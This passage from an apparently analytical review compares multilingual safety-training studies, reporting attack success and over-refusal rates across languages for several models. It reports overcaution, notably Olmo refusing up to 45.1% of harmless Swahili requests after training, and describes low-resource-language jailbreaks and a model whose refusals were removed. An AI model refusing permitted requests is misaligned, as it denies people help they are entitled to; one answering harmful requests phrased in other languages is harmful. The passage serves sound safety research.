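| Olmo | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.5 |

On HarmBench, Olmo behaves as though the training had only lowered its threshold for refusing. On WildGuard, whose test requests resemble the training data, it learned to distinguish harmful from harmless requests somewhat better, but improved much less than the other two models. In English alone, Olmo's d′ on HarmBench rose from 3.5 to 4.0. The calculation is rough because it treats every answer that isn't unsafe as a refusal and uses averages over languages that may have different thresholds. Still, these results are what we would expect if a model pretrained almost entirely on English could learn from the new examples to refuse more in Korean but not to judge Korean requests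 much better.

Some of the needless refusals may be less serious than the rates suggest. When the researchers used a second judge and counted only full refusals, most of the over-refusal that SFT had added disappeared, so many of the answers first counted as refusals were probably partial or hedged. But that check covered only Apertus and Llama, not Olmo. Human raters also disputed many of the "harmless" labels, but all three models received the same prompts, so this can't easily explain Olmo's higher rate.

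### Individual languages

The averages hide large differences between languages. Each cell below gives the HarmBench rate, in per cent, before training and after DPO. Zulu and Welsh were not in the training data.

| Language | Attack success, Apertus | Attack success, Llama | Attack success, Olmo | Over-refusal, Apertus | Over-refusal, Llama | Over-refusal, Olmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 31.8, 1.3 | 15.3, 3.6 | 5.8, 23.1 | 0.0, 4.3 | 0.0, 4.5 | 0.6, 0.0 |
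| Yoruba | 26.7, 1.2 | 20.4, 2.4 | 15.7, 2.6 | 0.0, 27.3 | 0.0, 14.7 | 0.6, 9.7 |
| Swahili | 13.9, 1.4 | 16.8, 2.6 | 20.3, 1.0 | 7.1, 10.5 | 5.8, 5.6 | 0.3, 45.1 |
| Zulu | 12.4, 9.7 | 26.9, 6.4 | 16.7, 3.2 | 3.3, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.3, 10.1 |
| Korean | 16.6, 1.1 | 30.7, 2.1 | 38.6, 2.8 | 5.4, 10.3 | 1.0, 5.9 | 1.1, 36.2 |
| Welsh | 9.3, 1.3 | 10.7, 1.7 | 4.1, 2.6 | 3.4, 10.2 | 2.9, 13.3 | 5.4, 7.2 |

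After safety training, Olmo resisted attacks better but refused more harmless requests, most clearly in Swahili and Korean. In Swahili, its attack success rate fell from 20.3% to 1.0%, but its refusal rate for harmless requests rose to 45.1%. Llama's attack success rate fell by nearly the same amount, and it did not refuse more harmless requests.

Amharic looks like the best case for the pretraining view, but Olmo's result there probably rests on very few answers. Olmo had almost no Amharic text in pretraining, and its attack success in Amharic rose to 23.1% even though the safety data included the language. The same data made Apertus and Llama much safer. Olmo's rate may have risen because, before safety training, it wrote too little usable Amharic to give a harmful answer. However, at least one language in Olmo's final average had fewer than 30 scored answers, and 23.1% would fit 3 unsafe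 answers out of 13. Apertus's over-refusal rate in Yoruba may also rest on few answers, since it exactly matches 3 out of 11.

The starting rates also weaken a result from the panel of released models. In the panel, Apertus-8B seemed about equally safe in large languages and in four African ones (Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu), where attacks succeeded 8.1% of the time on average. In the training tables, its average attack success is 20.5% in the same four languages and 8.0% in the seven large ones. The African average is probably higher there because the training tables exclude unusable replies, which counted as safe in the panel, so Apertus-8B's apparent evenness in the panel came partly from replies that were unusable.

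After training, the African average was 4.8% for Apertus, 4.0% for Llama and 8.7% for Olmo (3.9% without the doubtful Amharic figure). Apertus's much larger share of non-English text gave it no visible advantage over Llama in these languages.

### Languages left out of the training data

HarmBench covers 16 languages that the training data doesn't, so it can test whether the safety training carries over to them. The table gives average attack success before training and after DPO.

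| Model | 43 trained languages (%) | 16 held-out languages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2, 1.1 | 11.0, 2.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0, 2.0 | 16.0, 2.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3, 2.8 | 15.1, 3.3 |

In all three models, most of the improvement carried over to the held-out languages, where attack success fell by 87% in Llama, 79% in Apertus and 78% in Olmo. After training, Apertus had the largest difference between trained and held-out languages, at 1.2 points. It should have done best if pretraining on a large share of non-English text made safety training carry over better.

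Hausa and Zulu account for most of that difference. Apertus still gave unsafe answers to 6.9% of harmful requests in Hausa and 9.7% in Zulu. It averaged 1.4% across the other 14 held-out languages. Many of these have a close relative in the training data. Bosnian speakers can understand Croatian and Serbian, for example, and Galician is close to Portuguese. But Basque and Georgian have no close relative in the data, and Apertus's rates for them were only 1.7% and 1.3%.

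The training also lowered attack success on culturally localized requests, to 0.1% in Apertus in both trained and held-out languages. In Llama, the rate fell to 0.7% in trained languages and 1.3% in held-out ones. Neuwinger and colleagues give no corresponding result for the trained Olmo.

### Base models without earlier safety training

All the chat models in these comparisons had already received safety training from their developers. Starting from base models mostly avoids this problem. Neuwinger and colleagues trained base models on their safety data without the general instructions, and tested them on MultiJail, the 315 prompts that Zhang and colleagues also used.

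| Base model | English, after SFT (%) | Nine other languages, after SFT (%) | Gap | English, after DPO (%) | Nine other languages, after DPO (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 3.2 | 2.0 | −1.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.6 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Of these comparisons, this one is closest to the proposed experiment, and the gap is again largest in Olmo. Apertus and Llama are hard to distinguish. Their English rates after SFT correspond to about ten and three unsafe answers respectively, so the two-point difference between their gaps could easily be due to chance. Olmo's rate in other languages is more than twice that of Apertus or Llama at both stages.

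Olmo's failures do not follow the usual resource tiers, though. After SFT, it gave unsafe answers to 4.5% of prompts in the high-resource languages (Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese), 7.0% in the medium-resource ones (Arabic, Korean and Thai) and 4.4% in the low-resource ones (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese). Olmo was pretrained on very little of any of these languages, so tiers based on the amount of web text may be a poor guide to which ones it handles well. It could also give fewer harmful answers in Javanese because it writes Javanese badly.

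The comparison also lacks multilingual over-refusal rates for Llama and Olmo, which matter given what happened to the chat version of Olmo. The label "base model" can also be misleading, because the developers of Apertus and Olmo put instructions into the last part of pretraining. The base version of Apertus 1.5 gave no unsafe answers to the English MultiJail prompts even before this safety training.

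Earlier safety training seems to have mattered little for Apertus. After training on the full SFT data, the base model's attack success rate on HarmBench was 3.8% in English and 3.3% on average, close to the chat model's rates after the same training. It also made little difference to start from an earlier version of Olmo that had been through only its developers' SFT. After DPO, that version refused 19.4% of harmless requests outside English, almost the same as the 19.8% above. Olmo's over-refusal is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one run or starting point, although the researchers did not repeat any setting with different random choices.

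### Differences in the training and the judging

The safety training differed slightly between models. Apertus trained on all 2.26 million examples, while Llama and Olmo trained on a sample of 400,000 with the same proportions of each kind. The researchers also trained Apertus with different software, which packed several examples into each sequence. The DPO pairs came from each model's own answers, so they differed between models by design. SFT is therefore the fairer stage for comparing Llama with Olmo, because both had the same sample size and software.

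Nearly three quarters of the SFT signal came from general instructions, which can affect safety even though they contain no safety examples. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training on harmless data changed safety by different amounts in different models and languages, and that unsafe compliance rose fourfold in some cases. So part of the difference between Olmo and Llama could come from how the general instructions affected each model.

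Automatic judges disagreed considerably about which answers were unsafe. Neuwinger and colleagues had two other models grade a sample of 5,000 answers from Apertus and Llama. For attack success, their Cohen's kappas with the main judge were 0.40 and 0.46. The main judge was the strictest. It marked 1,134 of the sampled answers to harmful requests as unsafe, and Llama-3.3-70B marked only 523 of those as unsafe. Agreement was better in English than in other languages, which could distort the measured gap. Agreement on over-refusal was much higher, with a kappa of 0.90.

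The overall improvement does not depend on the judge. With all three judges, attack success fell by at least 6.5 points between the released chat models and the DPO versions on both test sets. The size of the gap is less certain. On HarmBench, Llama's starting gap in this sample was 5.7 points with the main judge and 10.5 with Llama-3.3-70B. For Apertus, there was no gap with one of the other judges. This check did not include Olmo, and it cannot confirm the final gaps, which are only one or two points.

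### Two readings of the result

On the rival view, the striking result is that safety training removed most of the original gaps. A developer with an English-centric model could use this training to remove most of its unsafe answers in other languages without pretraining it again. Llama's gap fell from 6.0 points to 1.0 after SFT, with a mixture that contained only 8% multilingual text. The effect carried over to languages that the safety data didn't include.

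Supporters of the pretraining view can cite Olmo, which refused twice as many harmless requests as Llama after SFT. Both models had the same number of examples and the same software, so neither factor explains the difference. Olmo's attack success was also low largely because it refused more, which would not satisfy the earlier definition of uniform safety.

Both readings fit the results if a model needs a certain amount of text in other languages, beyond which more text makes little difference to this kind of training. Olmo would fall below that amount, and Llama and Apertus above it. This would support adding other languages to an English-only mixture but would give no reason to make the languages' shares equal. The results also don't show whether the share of text in other languages matters or the quantity. If the 8-billion-parameter Llama had the same mixture as the largest version, such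 text made up only 8% of its training run but came to more than a trillion tokens.

Even this limited conclusion assumes that language mixture is what sets Olmo apart. Olmo also trained on well under half as many tokens as Apertus or Llama, with different code, mathematics and web text. Its over-refusal doesn't closely follow the scarcity of text in each language, either. After safety training, it refused 17.4% of harmless requests in French, up from 7.3%, but only 7.2% in Welsh, which has far less text on the web.

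The training setup is a less likely explanation for the similarity between Llama and Apertus, because Apertus had more than five times as many examples, which should have helped it. However, Llama lost more of its other abilities. Its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics in English, fell from 84.0% to 68.5%, while Apertus fell from 63.3% to 51.4% and Olmo from 83.0% to 76.2%. The researchers suspect that aggressive fine-tuning caused these losses, and gentler fine-tuning might avoid some of them.

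## How far safety training alone can close the gap

The hardest test of the rival view is when a developer can't change the pretrained model at all. Safety training alone then has to make the model nearly equally safe in every language, without adding needless refusals or damaging its other abilities. There is reason to expect this to work, because refusing is a simple behavior and many models that answer harmful Swahili requests already represent them as harmful. A little training might be enough to link that representation to refusal. Aziz and colleagues partly did this by using a few dozen examples per language to reset a threshold.

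People who argue for closing the gap through safety training may be making any of three claims. The strongest is that English safety data is enough, because refusals learned in English carry over to other languages. A weaker claim is that safety data is enough if it covers many languages. The third is only that changing post-training has a larger effect than changing the pretraining mixture. Four studies from 2026 kept the pretrained models fixed and varied what came afterwards, so they can test whether English or multilingual data is enough. They can't show which stage has the larger effect, because that requires varying both.

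### English or multilingual data for 12 European languages

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* introduces RefusEU, a collection of harmful requests in 12 European languages, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani started with two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, that no longer refused requests because other developers had removed their refusal direction. They then trained the models with DPO on different selections of languages and tested each resulting model on 1,400 new requests per language.

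The table gives attack success rates in per cent and safety gaps in points. The Slavic and Baltic average covers Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. The other languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese.

| Model or DPO data | Pairs | 8B: English | 8B: Slavic and Baltic | 8B: gap | 70B: English | 70B: Slavic and Baltic | 70B: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
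| Released chat model | – | 0.6 | 18.5 | 10.5 | 3.3 | 4.4 | −0.3 |
| Refusal removed | – | 74.7 | 59.0 | −16.7 | 81.1 | 68.7 | −14.4 |
| English only | 2,889 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 9.1 | 5.5 |
| Six large languages | 17,334 | 0.6 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.5 | 2.9 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 2.9 | −0.4 |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.2 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

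In the 70-billion-parameter model, safety training on English data alone left attack success at 19.8% in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, while training on data in all 12 languages nearly closed the gap. The 12-language set was also 12 times as large, but quantity alone does not explain the improvement well. Training on the six large languages used six times as many pairs as English alone and lowered average attack success in the Slavic and Baltic languages from 9.1% to 5.2%. Adding data in the Slavic and Baltic languages only doubled the number of pairs, yet it lowered that average to 0.8%.

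Results from the smaller model contradict the researchers' conclusion that English training is not enough. They write that balanced data gave the lowest attack success rates in both models, but in their table the 8-billion-parameter model was safer after English-only training than after balanced training. They also trained this model on each language separately, with equal numbers of pairs. The choice of language made a large difference, and English worked best. English training left attack success in Latvian at 6.2%, lower than the 8.1% after training on Latvian itself, while Latvian training left attack success in English at 35.0%.

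After English-only training, however, the 8-billion-parameter model replied in the language of the request much less often, with drops of nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in English still counts as safe. If the model switched to English only when refusing, users would lose little, but if it also answered harmless Czech questions in English, it would be a worse assistant.

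General knowledge hardly changed, with average scores on a multilingual multiple-choice test moving by less than half a point in every run. However, the smaller model's writing deteriorated more in the Slavic and Baltic languages than in the large languages. The main results leave out over-refusal, which is a serious omission because the preferred answer in every training pair was a refusal. The test requests also came from the same generator as the training data, which probably made them easier than unfamiliar requests.

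Removing one direction doesn't return a model to its state before safety training. Other effects of Meta's training probably remained, so DPO may have repaired an existing mechanism instead of building a new one. The released 70-billion-parameter model was already about equally safe in all 12 languages, and English-only DPO did not restore that evenness.

### A model that teaches itself

Good refusals in low-resource languages are expensive to write and hard to translate. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, avoided the need for them by using a model's behavior in English to train it in other languages. For a harmful request in Bengali, the method works as follows:

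1. Take the Bengali request and its English translation.
2. Make two copies of the model. Give one copy, the student, only the Bengali request. Give the other, the teacher, both versions and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali.
3. Let one of the copies write an answer.
4. At each token of that answer, compare the probabilities that the two copies assign to the possible next tokens.
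5. Adjust the student's parameters to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's, and leave the teacher unchanged.

The student learns to respond to a Bengali request as if it could also see the English version. The training data contains translated requests but no answers, because the model generates the answers itself.

The comparison in step 4 uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

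D = Σ p_S(v) log[p_S(v) / p_T(v)],

where p_S(v) and p_T(v) are the student's and teacher's probabilities for token v. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a harmful answer. If the teacher gives the refusal a probability of 90% and the student gives it 20%, D is 1.36. When the student's probability reaches 80%, D falls to 0.04.

Most tokens in an answer have little to do with safety, so the method gives each one a weight:

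w = (1 − H / log 32) × (1 − p_S(v*)),

where v* is the teacher's most likely token and H is the entropy of its 32 most likely tokens. The weight is high when the teacher is confident and the student disagrees. If the first factor is 0.8, a token to which the student gives only 10% gets a weight of 0.72, while one to which it gives 95% gets 0.04. In Llama-3-8B, adding the weights lowered the average failure rate from 3.3% to 2.0%.

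Qin and colleagues trained models on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested them on MultiJail in those languages and six others. They counted unsafe, unintelligible and irrelevant answers as failures, so their rates are higher than attack success rates as defined earlier. The table gives failure rates in per cent before and after training on answers the student wrote, and the gap in percentage points.

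| Model | English | Nine other languages | Gap | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.0, 0.3 | 24.4, 2.7 | 23.4, 2.4 | 32.1, 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3, 1.6 | 21.7, 6.4 | 14.4, 4.8 | 99.1, 33.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.7, 1.0 | 22.6, 11.0 | 8.9, 10.1 | 94.9, 67.6 |

Llama-3-8B improved about as much as Llama 2, and its Swahili rate fell from 69.5% to 4.1%. Swahili was not in the training data, so these gains had to carry over from other languages. Qwen3's gap widened because its English rate fell more than its average rate in other languages, and because most of its Swahili answers still failed.

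Self-distillation preserved general ability better than ordinary safety training did. On a multilingual knowledge test, Llama-3-8B scored 48.2% both before and after self-distillation, but only 17.7% after SFT on safe answers written by GPT-4o. The main results again do not include over-refusal rates. All the training requests came from a safety collection, so the student was not directly trained to keep answering harmless ones.

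### Training less than 1% of the parameters

If models refuse harmful requests through much the same internal mechanism in every language, a developer may not need to retrain the whole model. *Who Bridges Safety?* looked for neurons that contributed strongly to refusing harmful requests but not to answering ordinary ones. It linked neurons in neighbouring layers when they tended to be active together on harmful requests, or when changing one noticeably changed the other. It calls these links safety pathways, and it looked for the ones that English shares with each of the other languages.

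When the researchers replaced the activity of the shared pathways in Qwen3-8B with its average on harmless prompts, attack success outside English rose from 32.5% to 91.7% on one benchmark. Doing the same to an equal number of random pathways made almost no difference. Refusal in other languages therefore depends heavily on parts of the model that also produce refusals in English, which makes it more plausible that English safety data could be enough.

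The researchers next trained only the parameters in the English pathways, using English requests and safe answers, along with translations of both. In Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate on MultiJail fell from 14.6% to 1.3% in English, and from an average of 40.0% to 5.4% in Chinese, Korean, Bengali and Swahili. The gap between English and the other four languages narrowed from 25.4 points to 4.1. In Gemma-2-9B, the gap narrowed from 12.2 points to 1.3.

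Safety training on English data alone worked much better for Gemma than for Qwen3-8B. Gemma's average attack success on MultiJail fell from 12.3% to 3.9%, close to the 2.3% it reached with translations. Qwen3's average was 23.39% with English data alone and 8.29% with translations. It is unclear whether English training made Qwen3 more or less safe, because the paper may have swapped the starting rates for its two benchmarks. It gives a starting rate of 15.17%, which would mean that English training made the model less safe, but another table gives 28.11% for a different set of languages. In either case, Qwen3 still gave many unsafe answers after English training. The size of the benefit from translation is also uncertain, because translating the examples increased their number.

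Safety training also helped in languages missing from its data. The researchers left out each of five languages in turn and tested Gemma on the omitted one. Average attack success fell from 10.1% to 3.9%, although in Bengali it only fell from 13.0% to 7.3%. These figures are rough, since elsewhere the paper gives a Bengali rate of 20.3% for the same Gemma before this training. The judging is also uncertain, because GPT-4o and a second judge agreed on 97% of English answers but only 65% of Swahili ones.

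This study did measure over-refusal, using XSTest, a set of harmless requests originally written in English to look dangerous. Refusals fell from 0.8% to 0.4% in Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% in Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen3. On multilingual exam questions, all three models refused less than 1% of the time. But few exam questions resemble harmful requests, so the low rate doesn't rule out the kind of over-refusal that Olmo developed in Swahili and Korean. Llama's and Qwen3's scores for mathematics and general knowledge changed by at most 1.2 points.

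### Merging models without further training

A developer who already has one model trained for safety and another trained for Bengali can combine them without further training. Shin and Hwang (2026) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*. For each model, they trained one copy on about 2,000 English safety examples and four others, one per language, on 70,000 to 80,000 ordinary instructions in Korean, Bengali, Swahili or Telugu.

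To decide which copy should supply a layer, they measured how far training had moved that layer's parameters θ from their original values:

n = ‖θ_trained − θ_original‖ / ‖θ_original‖.

Dividing n by its total over all layers gives the layer's share of the change in that copy. The merged model takes each layer from the copy, safety or language, where its share is larger, but averages the two versions if the shares differ by 0.001 or less. In some cases, safety training mostly changed the middle layers while language training changed the bottom and top ones, but this pattern was less clear for Bengali and Swahili.

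The next table gives the average percentage of unsafe answers to MultiJail in the four languages. Each cell shows the results from two automatic judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen3Guard.

| Model | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 46.0, 32.6 | 41.4, 22.2 |
| Trained on ordinary instructions | 53.9, 37.8 | 51.9, 32.3 |
| Trained on English safety data | 24.2, 16.0 | 41.3, 21.6 |
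| Merged by layer | 31.4, 18.7 | 38.1, 21.5 |

Training on the ordinary instructions had made both models less safe. In Korean, it had raised Qwen3's rate from 10.7% to 44.6%, according to Gemma 3. So more text in a language can make a model less safe in that language if the text contains no safety examples. Merging removed this harm, but it was no better than English safety training in Llama and only slightly better in Qwen3, so its main advantage is that it keeps whatever the language training added. On a mathematics test in the four languages, the merged Llama scored 50.2%, against 51.5% for the original, and the merged Qwen3 scored 55.4%, against 52.8%. The main results don't include over-refusal.

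The models trained only on English safety data are more relevant to the dispute. Their unsafe answers in English fell from 10.2% to 0.6% for Llama and from 21.9% to 1.9% for Qwen3. If Gemma 3 also judged the English answers, the gap between English and the four-language average narrowed from 35.8 to 23.6 points for Llama but doubled from 19.5 to 39.4 for Qwen3. Qwen3 became much safer in English, while its four-language average barely changed. Qwen3 also benefited less than the other model from training on English pathways alone.

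### What pretraining has to supply

All these methods depend on abilities that models acquire in pretraining. A model can't train itself to refuse in Bengali unless it already refuses in English and can connect the two versions of a request. Qin and colleagues list strong safety in the high-resource language as a requirement of their method. Evidence from inside models also supports this link to pretraining. According to *Who Bridges Safety?*, the internal signals that distinguish harmful requests generally match the English ones more closely in languages with more pretraining text, and languages such as Nepali may depend more on safety examples of their own.

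If pretraining sets the limit, safety training should fail in the languages a model learned least well in pretraining. Swahili is such a language for Qwen3. After a version of self-distillation that used the teacher's answers, 6.7% of its Swahili answers were unsafe and another 57.1% were unintelligible or irrelevant, so 63.8% still failed. The trained model reasoned safely in English and then couldn't write a proper reply in Swahili. This weakness may also explain why the two judges in the merging study disagreed so much about the original Qwen3's Swahili answers, one rating 72.9% unsafe and the other 27.2%.

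Llama 2 is a counterexample. Shen and colleagues' multilingual safety training largely failed on this model family, whose pretraining text was about 90% English and contained too little Bengali, Swahili or Javanese for Meta to list those languages. Yet self-distillation lowered the 7-billion-parameter chat model's failure rate from 49.5% to 5.7% in Bengali, from 32.1% to 3.2% in Swahili and from 9.5% to 1.3% in Javanese. The model apparently needed very little pretraining text in a language to learn to refuse in it.

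Safety training may not have been enough for Llama 2 to tell which requests to refuse. The model scored only 32% on the multilingual knowledge test, where guessing would score 25%. MultiJail has no harmless requests, so it can't show whether the model refuses everything in Swahili. The same uncertainty applies to most of the results in these four studies.

A model can refuse requests in a language without being able to write that language. On RefusEU, GPT-OSS-20B gave unsafe answers to no more than 2% of requests in any language, and it almost always refused with the same English sentence. A developer who accepts English refusals could therefore make Qwen3 safer in Swahili without improving its Swahili. The model would still be just as unhelpful with harmless Swahili requests, and only training on more Swahili text is likely to change that.

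The four studies don't test the objection where it is strongest. Their smallest models have about 7 billion parameters, and none of their languages has as little text as Kamba or Bashkir. RefusEU even counts Polish as low-resource. In that study, English-only training unexpectedly left the larger model less safe than the smaller one in the Slavic and Baltic languages. Language coverage didn't reliably predict the results either. Qwen3's developers pretrained it on an unusually large number of languages, yet the English-centric Llama models improved more in Swahili.

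### What it means for one stage to matter more

The claim that post-training matters more than the pretraining mixture is incomplete without the size of the change in each. An invented experiment illustrates this with two pretraining mixtures, one 95% English and one split equally among 20 languages. Models trained on each mixture then receive either English-only safety data or 5,000 safety examples in every language. The table shows the resulting safety gaps in points.

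| Pretraining mixture | English-only safety data | Multilingual safety data |
|---|---|---|
| 95% English | 30 | 4 |
| Equal shares | 10 | 2 |

Multilingual safety data narrows the gap by 26 points in the English-centric model but by only 8 in the balanced one. Balanced pretraining narrows it by 20 points when the safety data is in English but by only 2 when it is multilingual. The effect of each change depends on the other, which statisticians call an interaction. Its size here is the difference between the two effects of balanced pretraining, (30 − 10) − (4 − 2) = 18 points.

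Which change appears to matter more depends on how large the experimenter makes each one. Averaging the two effects of each change gives 17 points for the safety data and 11 for the mixture. If the multilingual set had only 50 examples per language, and the gaps in the right-hand column were 24 and 9, the averages would be 3.5 points for the safety data and 17.5 for the mixture. The smaller change to the safety data would reverse the ranking, even though the models and languages are the same. Comparing 95% English with 90% English, instead of with equal shares, could reverse it again.

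A developer might prefer to compare the two changes by training time. On Olmo 3's schedule, repeating the later training takes about nine days, and starting again with a new mixture takes about 56. In the original table, the developer of the English-centric model would gain 26 points in nine days with better safety data, or 20 points in 56 days with a new mixture. Better safety data would clearly be the better use of time, but that could remain true even if the mixture had the larger effect.

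Published experiments fill in only parts of such a table. The four studies in this section vary the safety data for fixed models, so each covers single rows. Neuwinger and colleagues trained Apertus, Llama and Olmo on multilingual safety data, which fills the multilingual column. Li and colleagues fill the English-only column, but for abusive language and with different models. Training Apertus, Llama and Olmo on the same number of refusals, all in English, would fill that column for harmful requests.
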